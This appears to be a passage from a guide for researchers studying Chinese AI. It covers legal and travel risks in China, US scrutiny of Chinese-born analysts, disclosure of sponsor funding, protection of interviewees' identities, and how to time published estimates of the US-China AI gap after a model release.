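On 30 November 2026, three American government bodies warned companies about working in China. WPXI reports that the advisory mentioned penalties for obeying American sanctions and export controls, and travel restrictions that could affect foreign and Chinese staff. Beijing called the advisory "malicious smearing" and said companies that obey the law have nothing to fear.

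It is hard to know what Chinese law forbids. Since July 2023 the counter-espionage law has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests", without saying which those are. In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does background checks, and detained five Chinese employees. Chinese authorities can also stop people from leaving the country, as they did with a Wells Fargo banker in 2025. Asking about chip yields or military uses of AI is riskier than asking about published rules. A visitor should get legal advice before the trip, carry a device with no old notes on it, and refuse any document marked internal. It is usually better to hold meetings in Singapore when possible.

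American suspicion also does harm. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen over his Chinese ties and then dropped the case. Sharing controlled chip technology with a foreign colleague can require an export licence even inside the United States. Analysts born in China often have relatives within Beijing's reach and colleagues who question their loyalty. A manager should let them turn down a trip or a contact without giving a reason.

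A team that takes money from Nvidia or Anthropic has a sponsor with a stake in chip policy, and should disclose this funding on the first page of any report on that policy. Paying researchers in China is difficult because foreign foundations must either register there or work through an approved local partner, and the grant may draw attention to whoever receives it.

Chinese contacts usually risk more than the people who interview them. A team should ask what it may quote, keep names out of shared files, and assume that the authorities can read messages on WeChat. Hiding a name may not be enough. afraw's *Topology of "China AI"* calls an engineer only "H" but also describes his education, his car and his online habits. He may well have agreed to this, but similar details could identify a more sensitive source.

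### When publishing feeds the race

Within a week of K3's launch, Trump was threatening to block Chinese models and Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Their complaints included distillation, so early estimates of the gap were not the only cause. But a report published that week with an estimate of "weeks behind" would have added to the pressure on officials and developers.

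Staying silent can also do harm, because the developer's own scores then go unchallenged. A team should delay a finding only to check it or to give defenders time to fix a flaw, and should not suppress one because it helps the wrong side of a policy argument. For a release like K3, that could mean publishing a short note on the first day about what Moonshot had left untested, and holding back any figure in months until a second measure was available. The headline should then give the range and the skill tested, since many readers, including officials, will read only the headline.
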